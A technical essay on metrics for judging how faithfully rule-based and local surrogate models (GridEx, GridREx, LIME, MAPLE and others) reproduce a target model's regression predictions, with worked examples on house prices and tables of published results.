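Each finished box becomes a rule that predicts the mean of f's predictions inside it. The standard deviation in step 3 equals the RMSE between f and a rule that always predicts the box's mean. The leaf with prices of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 600 has a standard deviation of 200, so with θ at 50, GridEx would cut it again. GridEx thus controls squared gaps while it builds the rules, although Sabbatini and colleagues judge the results by MAE and R². Predicting each box's median instead of its mean would lower the MAE on the inputs used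 for fitting or leave it unchanged.

They trained neural networks on six data sets, with 768 to 36,733 examples each, and extracted rules with ITER and GridEx. They used CART, a standard algorithm for building regression trees, as a benchmark. The first table below gives pairs of MAEs on test data. The first figure in each pair is the MAE between the rules' predictions and the network's (fidelity), and the second is between the rules' predictions and the true outcomes (accuracy).

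| Data set (number of features) | Network's own MAE | ITER | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial (2) | 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Power plant (4) | 4.16 | 3.77 / 5.37 | 2.61 / 4.37 | 2.44 / 4.49 |
| Airfoil noise (5) | 2.04 | 3.40 / 4.24 | 2.57 / 3.27 | 2.08 / 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency (8) | 2.70 | 2.37 / 3.52 | 1.23 / 2.65 | 0.59 / 2.78 |
| Gas turbine (10) | 3.16 | 7.88 / 8.77 | 5.51 / 6.79 | 3.53 / 4.88 |
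| Wine quality (11) | 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.24 / 0.65 |

The second table has the same layout but gives R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model with the same squared error as always predicting the mean.

| Data set | Network's own R² | ITER | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Power plant | 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.88 |
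| Airfoil noise | 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.86 |
| Gas turbine | 0.84 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.78 / 0.67 |
| Wine quality | 0.31 | −0.12 / −0.05 | 0.46 / 0.17 | 0.71 / 0.25 |

GridEx's predictions are closer to the network's than ITER's are on every data set, even though ITER's figures leave out up to 9.1% of the test inputs because none of its rules cover them. CART's predictions are closer still, except on the artificial data, where CART ties with GridEx. Sabbatini and colleagues attribute this to CART's larger number of rules and to the constant predictions of the other two algorithms. The number of rules is a plausible reason on four data sets, but on the power plant data CART is closer with 15 rules than GridEx is with 18. Constant predictions can't explain the difference, because CART's leaves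 also predict constants. A more likely cause is that CART searches for the best place to cut, while GridEx cuts its boxes into equal parts.

The power plant and energy rows show that a surrogate with a smaller gap to the network is not necessarily more accurate. On both, CART follows the network more closely than GridEx does but is less accurate. On the energy data, CART's MAE against the network is less than half of GridEx's (0.59 against 1.23), yet its error against the true outcomes is slightly larger. GridEx's rules there are slightly more accurate than the network itself, though a difference of 0.05 could easily be noise. CART's tree is the better choice for explaining the network, if its 40 rules are not too many. GridEx's 13 rules look better for replacing the network, because they are more accurate than CART's and there are fewer of them.

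### Later algorithms from the same group

The biggest reduction in the gap since GridEx came from giving up constant predictions. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) presented GridREx, which fits a linear formula inside each box. It also replaces the standard deviation with the MAE between the formula and f as the test for further cuts. This change is necessary because f's predictions can vary widely within a box even when a linear formula fits them perfectly.

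GridREx was tested on six data sets from StairwAI, a European research project. CReEPy, introduced in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2024), was compared with a new run of GridREx in a similar test. The table shows the MAE between the rules' predictions and the target model's, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Data set (number of inputs) | GridEx, 2022 | GridREx, 2022 | GridREx, 2024 | CReEPy, 2024 |
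|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5) | 14.6 (5) | 1.5 (3) | 2.0 (5) | 1.5 (3) |
| 2 (1) | 14.7 (5) | 3.3 (5) | 3.2 (5) | 3.3 (2) |
| 3 (1) | 14.9 (5) | 6.7 (5) | 6.6 (4) | 7.9 (3) |
| 4 (5) | 28.3 (5) | 21.9 (4) | 24.6 (4) | 26.8 (4) |
| 5 (1) | 2.2 (3) | 1.8 (5) | 2.3 (4) | 2.3 (2) |
| 6 (1) | 3.1 (5) | 0.7 (5) | 0.7 (5) | 0.7 (2) |

Linear formulas cut the gap by about 90% on data set 1, but by less than a quarter on data sets 4 and 5. On data set 4, ITER, with an MAE of 21.4, came slightly closer to the target model than GridREx did, but it used 83 rules and gave no prediction for nearly a tenth of the test inputs.

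The rule counts make the output of GridREx and CReEPy look somewhat simpler than it is. A constant rule predicts one number, whereas a linear rule with five inputs can contain six numbers, and the reader has to do arithmetic to use it. Sabbatini and Calegari (2022) acknowledge that formulas are harder to read than constants and describe scoring the difference as an open problem in *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes*.

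GridREx's tuning procedure, PEDRO, tries many settings to find a good compromise between the number of rules and their error. The user chooses whether to measure error against f or against the true outcomes, but Sabbatini and Calegari find that the choice makes little difference when f performs well. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the two distances can't differ by more than f's own error. On data set 1, where f's MAE is 0.4, GridREx's rules are 1.5 from f and 1.4 from the data. The choice matters much more on data set 3, where f's MAE is 8.3 and the rules are 6.7 from f and 11.3 from the data.

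CReEPy looks for clusters of similar inputs before drawing its boxes, and so avoids the equal cuts of GridEx and GridREx. Compared with the 2024 run of GridREx, it has fewer rules on five of the six data sets, but its gap is smaller on only one, equal on two and larger on three. On data set 4, even a CART tree with four constant leaves comes closer to the target model, with an MAE of 25.1. Sabbatini and Calegari report only the MAE in their regression table because the MSE and R² ranked the algorithms in the same order. In the GridEx results, too, no pair of algorithms changes places between MAE and R². But the rankings can easily differ on other data, as the leaf with one expensive house shows, and an extra column for the RMSE would take up very little room.

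*Hierarchical Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2025) presents HEx, which places smaller boxes inside larger ones and adds a default rule so that every input gets a prediction. HEx keeps an inner box only if its MAE is more than 0.6 · θ lower than the MAE in the rest of the surrounding box. HEx has the same R² as GridREx on all six regression data sets, and on one of them it needs one rule where GridREx needs two. The paper does not specify whether R² compares the rules with the target model or with the data, so the values could measure fidelity or accuracy. In later work, Sabbatini and Calegari (2026) aim for extracted rules that are also fair.

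Comparing these MAEs across data sets would be a mistake. GridREx's MAE is much lower on data set 5 (1.8) than on data set 3 (6.7), but so is its R² against the target model (0.19 versus 0.97). The target model's predictions on data set 5 vary so little that a single constant would have come almost as close to them.

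## Scores without units: R², relative error and skill

An MAE of 10 thousand euros is small if the target model prices villas and large if it prices parking spaces. The number also depends on the unit, since the same gaps give an MAE of 10 in thousands of euros and 10,000 in euros. To judge a surrogate on its own, or to compare surrogates of different target models, we need to divide the gap by another quantity in the same unit. Several divisors are common, and on the six houses the choice of divisor affects which surrogate ranks first.

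### R² against the target model's predictions

The most common score compares squared gaps with the variance of f's predictions:

R² = 1 − (mean squared gap) / (variance of f's predictions)

For the six houses, f's prices have a mean of 300 and a variance of about 4,667. Surrogates A and C have a mean squared gap of 100, so both have an R² of 1 − 100/4,667, or 0.979. B's mean squared gap is 600, which gives 0.871. A surrogate that matches f exactly scores 1, and one that predicts 300 for every house scores 0. R² has no lower limit. Converting all prices to dollars leaves it unchanged.

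High values can sound better than they are. Rearranging the formula gives

RMSE = (standard deviation of f's predictions) · √(1 − R²)

At an R² of 0.99, the RMSE is still a tenth of the standard deviation of f's predictions, and at 0.75 it is half.

R² divides by the variance of f's predictions, so it also depends on which houses are in the sample. Suppose f prices six similar flats alternately at 298 and 302. The variance is 4, so a surrogate that is off by 10 on every flat scores 1 − 100/4 = −24, although its gaps are the same size as A's and C's. A large spread can raise the score. If the sample is the original six houses plus a castle that f prices at 5,000, a surrogate that prices the castle correctly and every other house at 300 has an R² of 0.9985, even though it gives all six houses the same price.

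R² also depends on the scale of the predictions. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) explains a neural network that predicts the logarithm of a building's energy use. Taking logarithms shrinks differences between large numbers. Doing this to the house prices raises B's R² from 0.871 to 0.921, because B's only error is on the most expensive house. A less serious mistake is to swap f and g in the formula, which then divides by the variance of g's predictions and lowers B's score to 0.811.

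Some researchers use R² to describe the target model instead of the surrogate. The "linearity score" in *Faithful to What?* (2025) is the R² between a neural network and a linear surrogate that imitates it.

### R² around a single input

R²'s dependence on the spread of f's predictions matters most for local surrogates, because f often gives similar predictions for all the variations of one input. Suppose f's predictions for variations of one flat have a standard deviation of 500 euros, and the surrogate's RMSE is 450 euros. Its R² is 1 − (450/500)² = 0.19. For another flat, the standard deviation is 40,000 euros and the surrogate's RMSE is 12,000, so R² is 1 − (12,000/40,000)² = 0.91. The second surrogate has a much higher R² even though its RMSE is about 27 times as large.

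The low R² still shows that the first surrogate's coefficients account for little of f's variation, so nobody should read much into the sign of the coefficient for floor area. But someone who only wants to know what f would predict for similar flats can safely use the surrogate, because its errors are small. Reporting the RMSE next to R² lets readers see both.

A linear surrogate with an intercept, fitted by least squares, can't score below 0 on the variations it was fitted to, since setting all its other coefficients to zero would let it predict the mean. It can score below 0 on new variations, and a few very negative scores can distort an average. If nine explanations score 0.95 and a tenth scores −24, the mean is about −1.5, while the median, 0.95, describes the typical explanation much better.

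Formulas for local R² also differ in how they count the variations. Nanduri and colleagues weight each variation z by its closeness to x, as LIME does when it fits the surrogate:

R²(x) = 1 − Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of f over the neighbourhood. They found that LIME worked poorly on the energy model and attributed this to the very non-linear relation between building type and energy use.

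Nanduri and colleagues apply a similar formula to SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into a baseline and one contribution per feature. Their score compares f(x) with the sum of these parts, and it was 1.00 for a network that detects faults in a power system. As they explain, SHAP constructs the contributions to add up, with the baseline, to f(x). A score close to 1 is therefore nearly automatic and is not evidence that SHAP has divided the prediction correctly among the features.

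### What the toolkits report

Most of the common packages report R² or an equivalent. LIME's Python package computes it for every explanation. The R version, lime, prints it in a column called model_r2, with values of 0.67 to 0.70 in an example that classifies iris flowers. For the first flower, the target model gives the species a probability of 1 and the surrogate gives 0.991, so the two nearly agree at that flower even though R² over its neighbourhood is only 0.695. The Python package midlearn reports 1 − R², which is the squared gaps divided by the squared deviations of f's predictions from their mean. Lower is better on this score, and A would get 0.021 and B 0.129.

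In *Question. How good is my surrogate model?*, SamiurRahman1 (2022) asked the developers of interpret-community, another explanation toolkit, for simple alternatives to R². A developer replied that the toolkit used accuracy for classification and R² for regression, and had no other measures yet. The developer added that the score shows how well the surrogate fits the target model but "doesn't tell you how accurate the explanations themselves are". One suggestion in the exchange was to treat the target model's predictions as true labels and look for the kinds of input the surrogate gets wrong. This takes more work than reading a score, but it would immediately expose a surrogate like B.

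The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, advises users not to trust an explanation if the surrogate scores poorly. It also warns that a high score may only mean that the generated data were too easy and uniform.

### A test with neural decision trees

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses local R² to compare a linear formula, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree as surrogates. The neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree, then replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, so houses of 79 and 81 square metres get similar predictions even if the split is at 80. Training then adjusts the splits and leaf values to reduce the weighted squared gaps.

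The target model was a neural network with four hidden layers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos computed R² on variations of each input and averaged it over the data set. These are the results for their three regression tasks:

| Data set | Features | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house values | 8 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
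| Ames house prices | 80 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On the California data, the linear surrogate leaves about 70% of f's local variation unexplained, and the neural decision tree leaves 4%. Flat neighbourhoods can't explain this difference, because both surrogates approximate the same network. Comparisons between datasets are less safe. The linear surrogate scores 0.297 on California and 0.865 on Ames, but the lower score could come from larger gaps between surrogate and network or from flatter neighbourhoods, and one can't tell which without the gaps in dollars.

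On Ames, the linear formula clearly beats the neural decision tree, although the paper describes the improvement over the usual surrogates as consistent. All ten other LIME variants in the comparison also beat the tree, with scores from 0.720 to 0.913. The best of them, GLIME, keeps a linear surrogate and changes how LIME samples the variations. A plausible explanation for the tree's lower score is that the network is nearly linear around most Ames houses and a small tree can use only a few of the 80 features. On California, by contrast, none of the ten variants scores above 0.502.

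Some of the neural tree's advantage comes with a loss of readability. Because its splits are gradual, every leaf contributes to the prediction, and a single path from the root to a leaf gives only part of the calculation, though Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that one can still follow such a path.

### Relative error

Another way to remove the unit is to express each gap as a share of the price. Munoz and colleagues divide it by the larger of the two predictions, ignoring signs, and subtract the average from 1:

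score = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| / max(|f(xᵢ)|, |g(xᵢ)|)

The same formula appears in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.explainability.metrics.surrogate._regression*, part of a public Python library. On the six houses, A scores 0.965, B 0.975 and C 0.966, so B ranks first despite having the lowest R². B's only gap, 60 on the most expensive house, is a relative error of 15% there and averages 2.5% over all six houses. A's gaps of 10 range from 2.5% on house 6 to almost 5% on house 1.

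C scores slightly better than A because the formula gives a smaller error for an overestimate than for an underestimate of the same size. If f prices a house at 100, a surrogate that predicts 150 has a relative error of 50/150, or a third, while one that predicts 50 has a relative error of 50/100, or a half.

Relative error suits users who care more about a 10-thousand-euro gap on a cheap flat than on a villa. It works badly when predictions can be close to zero. Suppose f predicts how much a house will gain in value next year, in thousands of euros. If f predicts 0.1 and g predicts −0.1, the gap is only 200 euros, but the relative error is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the score is −1, the lowest possible. If f instead predicts house prices, and g predicts 300 thousand euros where f predicts 100 thousand, the gap is 200 thousand euros but the score is higher, at 0.33. Relative error would be a very poor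 choice for Craven's exchange-rate network, because most of its forecasts were close to zero.

The formula also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If f predicts 1 °C and g predicts 2 °C, the score is 0.5. In kelvins, the same predictions are 274.15 and 275.15, and the score is 0.996. R² would be the same on both scales.

When all predictions are far from zero, a surrogate that has learned nothing can still score high. A surrogate that predicts a price of 300 for all six houses scores 0.82, though its R² is 0. For the six flats, where f predicts 298 or 302, the same constant scores 0.993.

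Munoz and colleagues tested the measure on US crime data, using a three-level decision tree as the surrogate for four target models. The scores were 0.770 for XGBoost, 0.763 for a random forest, 0.674 for a linear model, and 0.480 for a neural network. The researchers read the network's low score as a sign of more complex decision-making, but the measure itself could also be responsible. The models' errors against the true crime rates were only about 0.14 to 0.18, so the rates are small numbers, and a linear model or a neural network can easily predict values near or below zero. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a negative rate if none of those outcomes is negative. Computing R² for the same four pairs would help settle the question.

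For classifiers, Munoz and colleagues call the agreement rate "surrogate fidelity", and it ranged from 0.856 to 0.895 on census data. These figures measure something different from the 0.770 for crime rates, although they look comparable. The library's use of the label is also confusing, because its summary function for regression takes the "Surrogate Fidelity" value from another function and lists 0 as the ideal instead of 1.

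Dividing the total gap by the total of f's prices avoids most of the problems caused by prices near zero. The result is 60/1,800, or 3.3%, for all three surrogates, so they tie again, as they do on MAE. But this score still depends on where zero lies, and a constant surrogate can still score well.

### Skill against a stated reference

Weather forecasters have long judged a forecast by how much it improves on a simple alternative, such as the average for the season. Burger carries this over to surrogates. Let r be a reference predictor and let D be the mean squared gap. Then

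skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A skill of 1 means that g matches f exactly, 0 means that g is as far from f as the reference is, and a negative value means that g is further from f than the reference is.

R² is a special case. If r always predicts the mean of f's predictions, D(r, f) is the variance of those predictions, and the two formulas are identical. For any other constant c, the decomposition into offset and scatter gives

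D(c, f) = variance of f's predictions + (c − mean of f's predictions)²

The mean is therefore the hardest constant to beat, and a careless or dishonest choice of reference makes any surrogate look better. For example, if the reference prices every house at 200, D(r, f) is 14,667 and B's skill is 0.959. Readers can't interpret a skill score unless they know the reference.

A constant is easy to beat, however. A stricter reference is the three-leaf tree that predicts 220 for small houses, 300 for medium and 380 for large. If houses 1 and 2 are small, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 large, the tree differs from f by 20 on each, so its mean squared gap is 400. Relative to this tree, A and C have a skill of 1 − 100/400 = 0.75, and B has 1 − 600/400 = −0.5. By this measure, B matches f less closely than the simple tree does, despite its R² of 0.871.

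The sale prices are an even more revealing reference. Suppose f's RMSE against them is 25, so that D(r, f) is 625. The sale prices then have an R² of 0.866 against f's predictions, although they contain no information about f's mistakes. B's skill relative to them is only 0.04, while A's and C's is 0.84. Most of B's R² could come from the fact that B and f both follow the market. For new houses with no sale price, a readable model trained directly on past sales can serve as the reference. If the surrogate doesn't match f more closely than that model does, there was no benefit in fitting it to f's predictions.

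A linear formula is a natural reference for more complicated surrogates. When g and r face the same inputs, their skill follows from their R² values:

skill = 1 − (1 − R² of g) / (1 − R² of r)

From the averages that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report, the neural decision tree's skill over the linear surrogate is roughly 0.94 on California, 0.30 on Diabetes and −1.1 on Ames. Some readers would reasonably decide that the improvement on Diabetes isn't worth an explanation that is harder to understand.

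Burger's tests used a classifier's probabilities and only a constant reference. Skill was much lower close to the explained inputs than across their neighbourhoods. The formula also works with other gap measures. For example, if D is the MAE and r predicts the median of f's prices, all three surrogates have a skill of 1 − 10/60, or 0.83.

### Correlation and rank correlation

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists Pearson correlation in its online catalogue of ways to compare a surrogate's outputs with the target model's. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of predictions divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the six houses, it is 0.989 for A, 0.954 for B and exactly 1 for C, although C misprices every house by 10.

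Adding a constant to all of g's predictions, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, doesn't change their correlation with f. A surrogate that halves every price also has a correlation of 1 with f, but its R² is about −4.1. The squared correlation is the R² that g would have if its predictions were shifted and rescaled to fit f as well as possible. Some programs and textbooks also call the squared correlation R², so C's "R²" can be 1 or 0.979 depending on the formula.

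Rank correlation discards even more information. Spearman's version replaces each price with its rank, from cheapest to most expensive, and correlates the ranks. A and C both score 1 because they put the houses in the same order as f. B swaps houses 5 and 6 and scores 0.943.

Sometimes only the order of the predictions matters. If a city can inspect 50 buildings and picks those with the highest predicted energy use, a surrogate that doubles every prediction leads to the same 50 visits. But only a small part of the order may be relevant. Someone who just wants to know which of the six houses has the highest prediction from f gets the wrong answer from B, despite its high rank correlation. For the city, the share of f's top 50 that also appears in g's top 50 would be a better measure than a correlation over all buildings.

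A buyer who wants to know whether a better house is worth the extra money needs accurate price differences, not just the correct order. A gets those differences wrong despite having a perfect rank correlation.

### Agreement measures from medicine

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they ask whether a cheap blood-pressure monitor can replace an expensive one. The readings will almost certainly correlate, since both devices measure the same patients, but a monitor that always reads 10 points too high could still lead to wrong treatment. Two standard tools account for such an offset.

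The concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, adds the offset to the denominator of a correlation:

concordance = 2 · covariance / [variance of f + variance of g + (mean of g − mean of f)²]

Concordance is 0.989 for A, 0.924 for B and 0.989 for C. C no longer has a perfect score, but the drop is small because an offset of 10 is small compared with the spread of the prices. If f's predictions had a variance of 4, the same offset would reduce the concordance to 8/108, or 0.07, while the correlation would remain 1. Concordance therefore depends on spread, as R² does.

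The coefficient is also a skill score. Its denominator is the mean squared gap expected if g's predictions were shuffled at random among the houses, and the coefficient equals one minus the ratio of the actual mean squared gap to this expected one. Cohen's kappa makes much the same correction for labels.

Martin Bland and Douglas Altman took a different approach in the 1980s and kept the unit. Their limits of agreement are

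mean signed difference ± 1.96 · standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between these limits. Using the variances from the six houses, the limits are −19.6 and 19.6 for A, −53.8 and 33.8 for B, and 10 and 10 for C. Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 when estimating the variance, which would widen A's and B's limits a little. C's limits coincide because its error is a constant offset. B's limits are misleading because its differences are far from normally distributed. B never overprices a house, and its only error, −60, falls outside the limits.

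Bland and Altman also recommended plotting the differences against the size of the measurement. For a surrogate, this plot would show whether the differences grow with the price, which none of the single scores can show.

| Score | A | B | C | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.979 | 0.871 | 0.979 | The size of the gaps in euros |
| One minus mean relative error | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.966 | Whether g does better than a constant |
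| Skill against the three-leaf tree | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | The size of the gaps in euros, and how good the tree is |
| Pearson correlation | 0.989 | 0.954 | 1 | Any constant offset or positive factor |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.943 | 1 | Everything except the order |
| Concordance | 0.989 | 0.924 | 0.989 | The size of the gaps in euros, and whether they come from offset or scatter |
| Limits of agreement (thousands of euros) | −19.6 to 19.6 | −53.8 to 33.8 | 10 to 10 | How much f's predictions vary, and whether a few houses cause most of the gap |

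## Where the gap is measured

Every gap measure summarises a set of inputs, and changing the inputs can change the result. Surrogate B has an MAE of 10 thousand euros because all six houses have the same weight. If half of an agency's enquiries concern houses like house 6, B's average gap per enquiry is 30 thousand euros. If nobody asks about such houses, B's average gap is zero. A and C stay at 10 thousand euros in both cases because their gaps are the same on every house.

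A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without its evaluation distribution, the distribution of inputs on which someone measured the gap. Writing μ for that distribution, the mean squared gap is

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from μ

The surrogate also has a fitting distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs used to fit it. Burger uses separate symbols for the two distributions because they often differ, sometimes by design and sometimes by oversight.

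### Fresh inputs and different inputs

Measuring the gap on the surrogate's training inputs is one way to get a flattering score. A regression tree with one leaf per training house has a gap of zero on those houses, however poorly it matches f elsewhere. Testing on held-out inputs avoids this problem, and anyone who can query f can generate an unlimited number of them.

The other mistake is to draw fresh inputs from the wrong distribution. A surrogate fitted to city flats may do well on thousands of new city flats and still be useless for villas, and testing it on more city flats won't reveal this.

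Suppose f prices a flat at 240 thousand euros, and prices a similar flat with t more square metres at 240 + 2.5t + 0.02t². We generate many variations of the flat, with t normally distributed around zero and a standard deviation of 20, and fit a line by least squares. The term 0.02t² averages 8 and has no linear trend, so the surrogate is 248 + 2.5t. Its gap at any t is 0.02 · |t² − 400|. Here is the RMSE of this one surrogate under several evaluation distributions:

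| Evaluation distribution of t | RMSE (thousands of euros) |
|---|---|
| The flat itself (t = 0) | 8.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 6.6 |
| Normal, standard deviation 20 (as in fitting) | 11.3 |
| Even spread from −34.6 to 34.6 (also standard deviation 20) | 7.2 |
| Normal, standard deviation 40 | 51.2 |

The second and last rows differ by a factor of almost eight. The two rows with a standard deviation of 20 even lead to opposite conclusions about whether the surrogate does better or worse than average at the flat it is supposed to explain.

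### How regions add up

Suppose we divide n inputs into regions, with nₖ of them in region k. Grouping the squared gaps by region gives

overall mean squared gap = Σ (nₖ / n) · (mean squared gap in region k)

The overall figure is an average of the regional ones, weighted by the share of the sample in each region. For surrogate B, the mean squared gap is 0 for the two cheapest houses and the middle two, and 1,800 for the two most expensive. Each pair has a weight of one third, so the overall figure is 600. A region with few sample points can have a very large gap and barely change the average.

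The MAE and the agreement rate split up by region in the same way, but R² doesn't, because each region has its own variance. Surrogate A has an R² of 0.75 within each of the three pairs but 0.979 over all six houses, because most of the variation in f's prices is between the pairs.

### Larger gaps near the explained input

Burger tested how much this weighting can hide. The data were 2,000 points in two interleaved half-moons, one per class, and the target model was a neural network that predicts the probability of one class. Burger picked 50 locations where this probability was between 0.49 and 0.51 and explained each with a logistic surrogate, a formula whose output also runs from 0 to 1. Burger fitted each surrogate on 3,000 normally distributed variations, with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and evaluated it on 4,500 new ones. The skill scores compare each surrogate with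 a constant, the network's average prediction on the fitting variations.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of evaluation inputs | Mean squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The regional gaps, weighted by their shares, add up to the overall gap, apart from rounding. The gap near the explained points is twice the overall gap. At the points themselves, where the network's probability is about 0.5, the surrogate is off by 0.19 on average. The pattern was the same whether Burger fitted the surrogates to the network's probabilities or only to its labels.

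These outputs are probabilities, and Burger leaves regression to future work. Some of the result still applies to regression, because the weighting is arithmetic and the shares depend only on how one generates the inputs. In two dimensions, a standard normal distribution puts 1 − exp(−r²/2) of its inputs within a distance r of the centre, or 4.4% for r = 0.3. With ten features, the share within 0.3 is less than two in a billion, so a sample of any practical size would contain no inputs from that region.

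The doubling of the gap probably does not carry over to regression. All 50 points lie where the probability crosses 0.5. Further out, the probability tends to level off near 0 or 1, and a logistic surrogate levels off too, so it matches the outer region easily. House prices don't level off like this. For the flat above, the squared gap is 64 at the flat itself but averages 128 under the fitting distribution, so the overall score overstates the gap at the flat. The only safe conclusion for regression is that the gap near the explained input has to be measured separately.

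### Inputs that cannot exist

Generated variations may also describe impossible cases. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Burger then generated 5,000 variations for each of 250 people by adding normally distributed noise. About 73% of these variations broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative.

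This happens because, if a person has no capital gains or losses, symmetrical noise makes each figure negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between the features didn't reduce violations (73.2%, against 72.9% with independent noise). Resampling real records of similar people produced no violations. LIME's own generator broke the constraints in only 0.2% of cases, but it was tested on a different set of six features that didn't include capital gains or losses.

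An input can also be possible but very unlikely, such as a flat of 40 square metres with nine bedrooms. In a dataset of breast tumours, the radius and the perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding noise to each feature independently produced unusual combinations of the two in 66% of variations, compared with 12% for noise that kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly related, both rates were about 7%.

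None of this involves the target model's output, so it also applies to regression. The model f will return a price for the nine-bedroom flat, and fitting that price will make the surrogate less accurate on flats that exist. If the evaluation uses the same generator, the surrogate will score better for doing so. Strange inputs are legitimate for studying how f handles them, but the score then describes f's behaviour on strange inputs.

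### Different coefficients, similar gaps

Burger's third experiment varied the fitting distribution and kept the evaluation distribution fixed. The target model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), predicted a probability from six Adult features. For each of 250 people, Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to fit six linear surrogates, each on variations of that person's data generated in a different way, and evaluated all six on the 50 most similar real people in held-out data. The last two columns compare each surrogate with the one in the first row.

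| How Burger generated the variations | Mean squared gap | Distance between coefficients | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records of similar people | 0.00642 | – | – |
| The same, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
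| LIME's own generator | 0.01718 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

In the first five rows, the gap barely changes, but the explanation does. Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five, and even a second draw from the same records changed it for one in twelve. LIME's own generator produces coefficients and a gap that are both far from the rest. It differs from the others in several ways, including how far its variations spread, so the experiment can't show why its results differ.

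This experiment is the closest of the three to regression. The surrogates were linear and treated the probability as an ordinary number, so they sometimes predicted values below 0 or above 1. I expect the same pattern for prices, because several sets of coefficients can fit about equally well when features are correlated.

### Buying fidelity with a smaller neighbourhood

The easiest way to improve a local surrogate's score is to make it cover less. If we generate variations of the flat with a standard deviation of 10 square metres instead of 20, least squares gives 242 + 2.5t, and the RMSE, measured on the surrogate's own neighbourhood, falls from 11.3 to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 5, it is 0.7. Each halving of the width divides the RMSE by four, and the formula is no harder to read. But the formula also applies to fewer flats, and the RMSE doesn't measure that loss of coverage.

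The rule of four holds for smooth curves, but the output of a tree-based model is constant between jumps. If f jumps at the explained input, narrowing the neighbourhood does not change a linear surrogate's RMSE. If f does not jump there, a surrogate fitted in a narrow enough neighbourhood has coefficients of zero and a gap of zero, so it gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing.

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. At equal complexity and fidelity, they prefer the surrogate with more coverage, because it generalises further. A user can fix any two and see what is possible for the third, such as how large a region a three-term formula can cover at a given fidelity. They also suggest looking at a range of radii instead of just one. In one demonstration, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, on different random samples,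 and plotted the fidelity and the coefficients with their spread.

The experiments all use classifiers. Even the numeric outcome in the diabetes data, disease progression, is split at its median to make two classes. For a regression model, the same plot would show RMSE, in the outcome's unit, against the radius. A reader could then see how large the radius can get before the formula's error exceeds, say, 5,000 euros.

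### How local methods choose the neighbourhood

Two of the six methods that Poyiadzi and colleagues compare, GSLS and LORE, build the neighbourhood around the boundary between classes. A regression model has no such boundary, so its users need another definition of "near".

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, use the data to set the width of the neighbourhood around x. Their method, MAPLE, trains a random forest on f's predictions and weights each training input by how often it shares a leaf with x. It then uses these weights to fit a linear formula to the most useful features. The forest splits more finely where f is steep, so the neighbourhood is narrower there than where f is flat.

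They also objected to the usual test, which compared g with f only at x. A surrogate that returns the constant f(x) for every input passes that test perfectly but explains nothing. They proposed drawing new inputs around x and measuring the gap there. A later paper calls the older test "point fidelity" and the new one "neighbourhood fidelity".

MAPLE had a lower RMSE than LIME on seven of eight regression datasets, with all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and test inputs drawn within about 0.1 of x on each feature. The gap was wide on the housing data (0.206 against 0.366) but narrow on the communities data (0.323 against 0.338). LIME had the lower RMSE on the eighth dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Plumb and colleagues widened the test neighbourhood to 0.25, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features and MAPLE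 on four others. They consider 0.25 unreasonably wide for a local explanation in many dimensions. They may be right, but the ranking then depends on a judgement about what counts as local.

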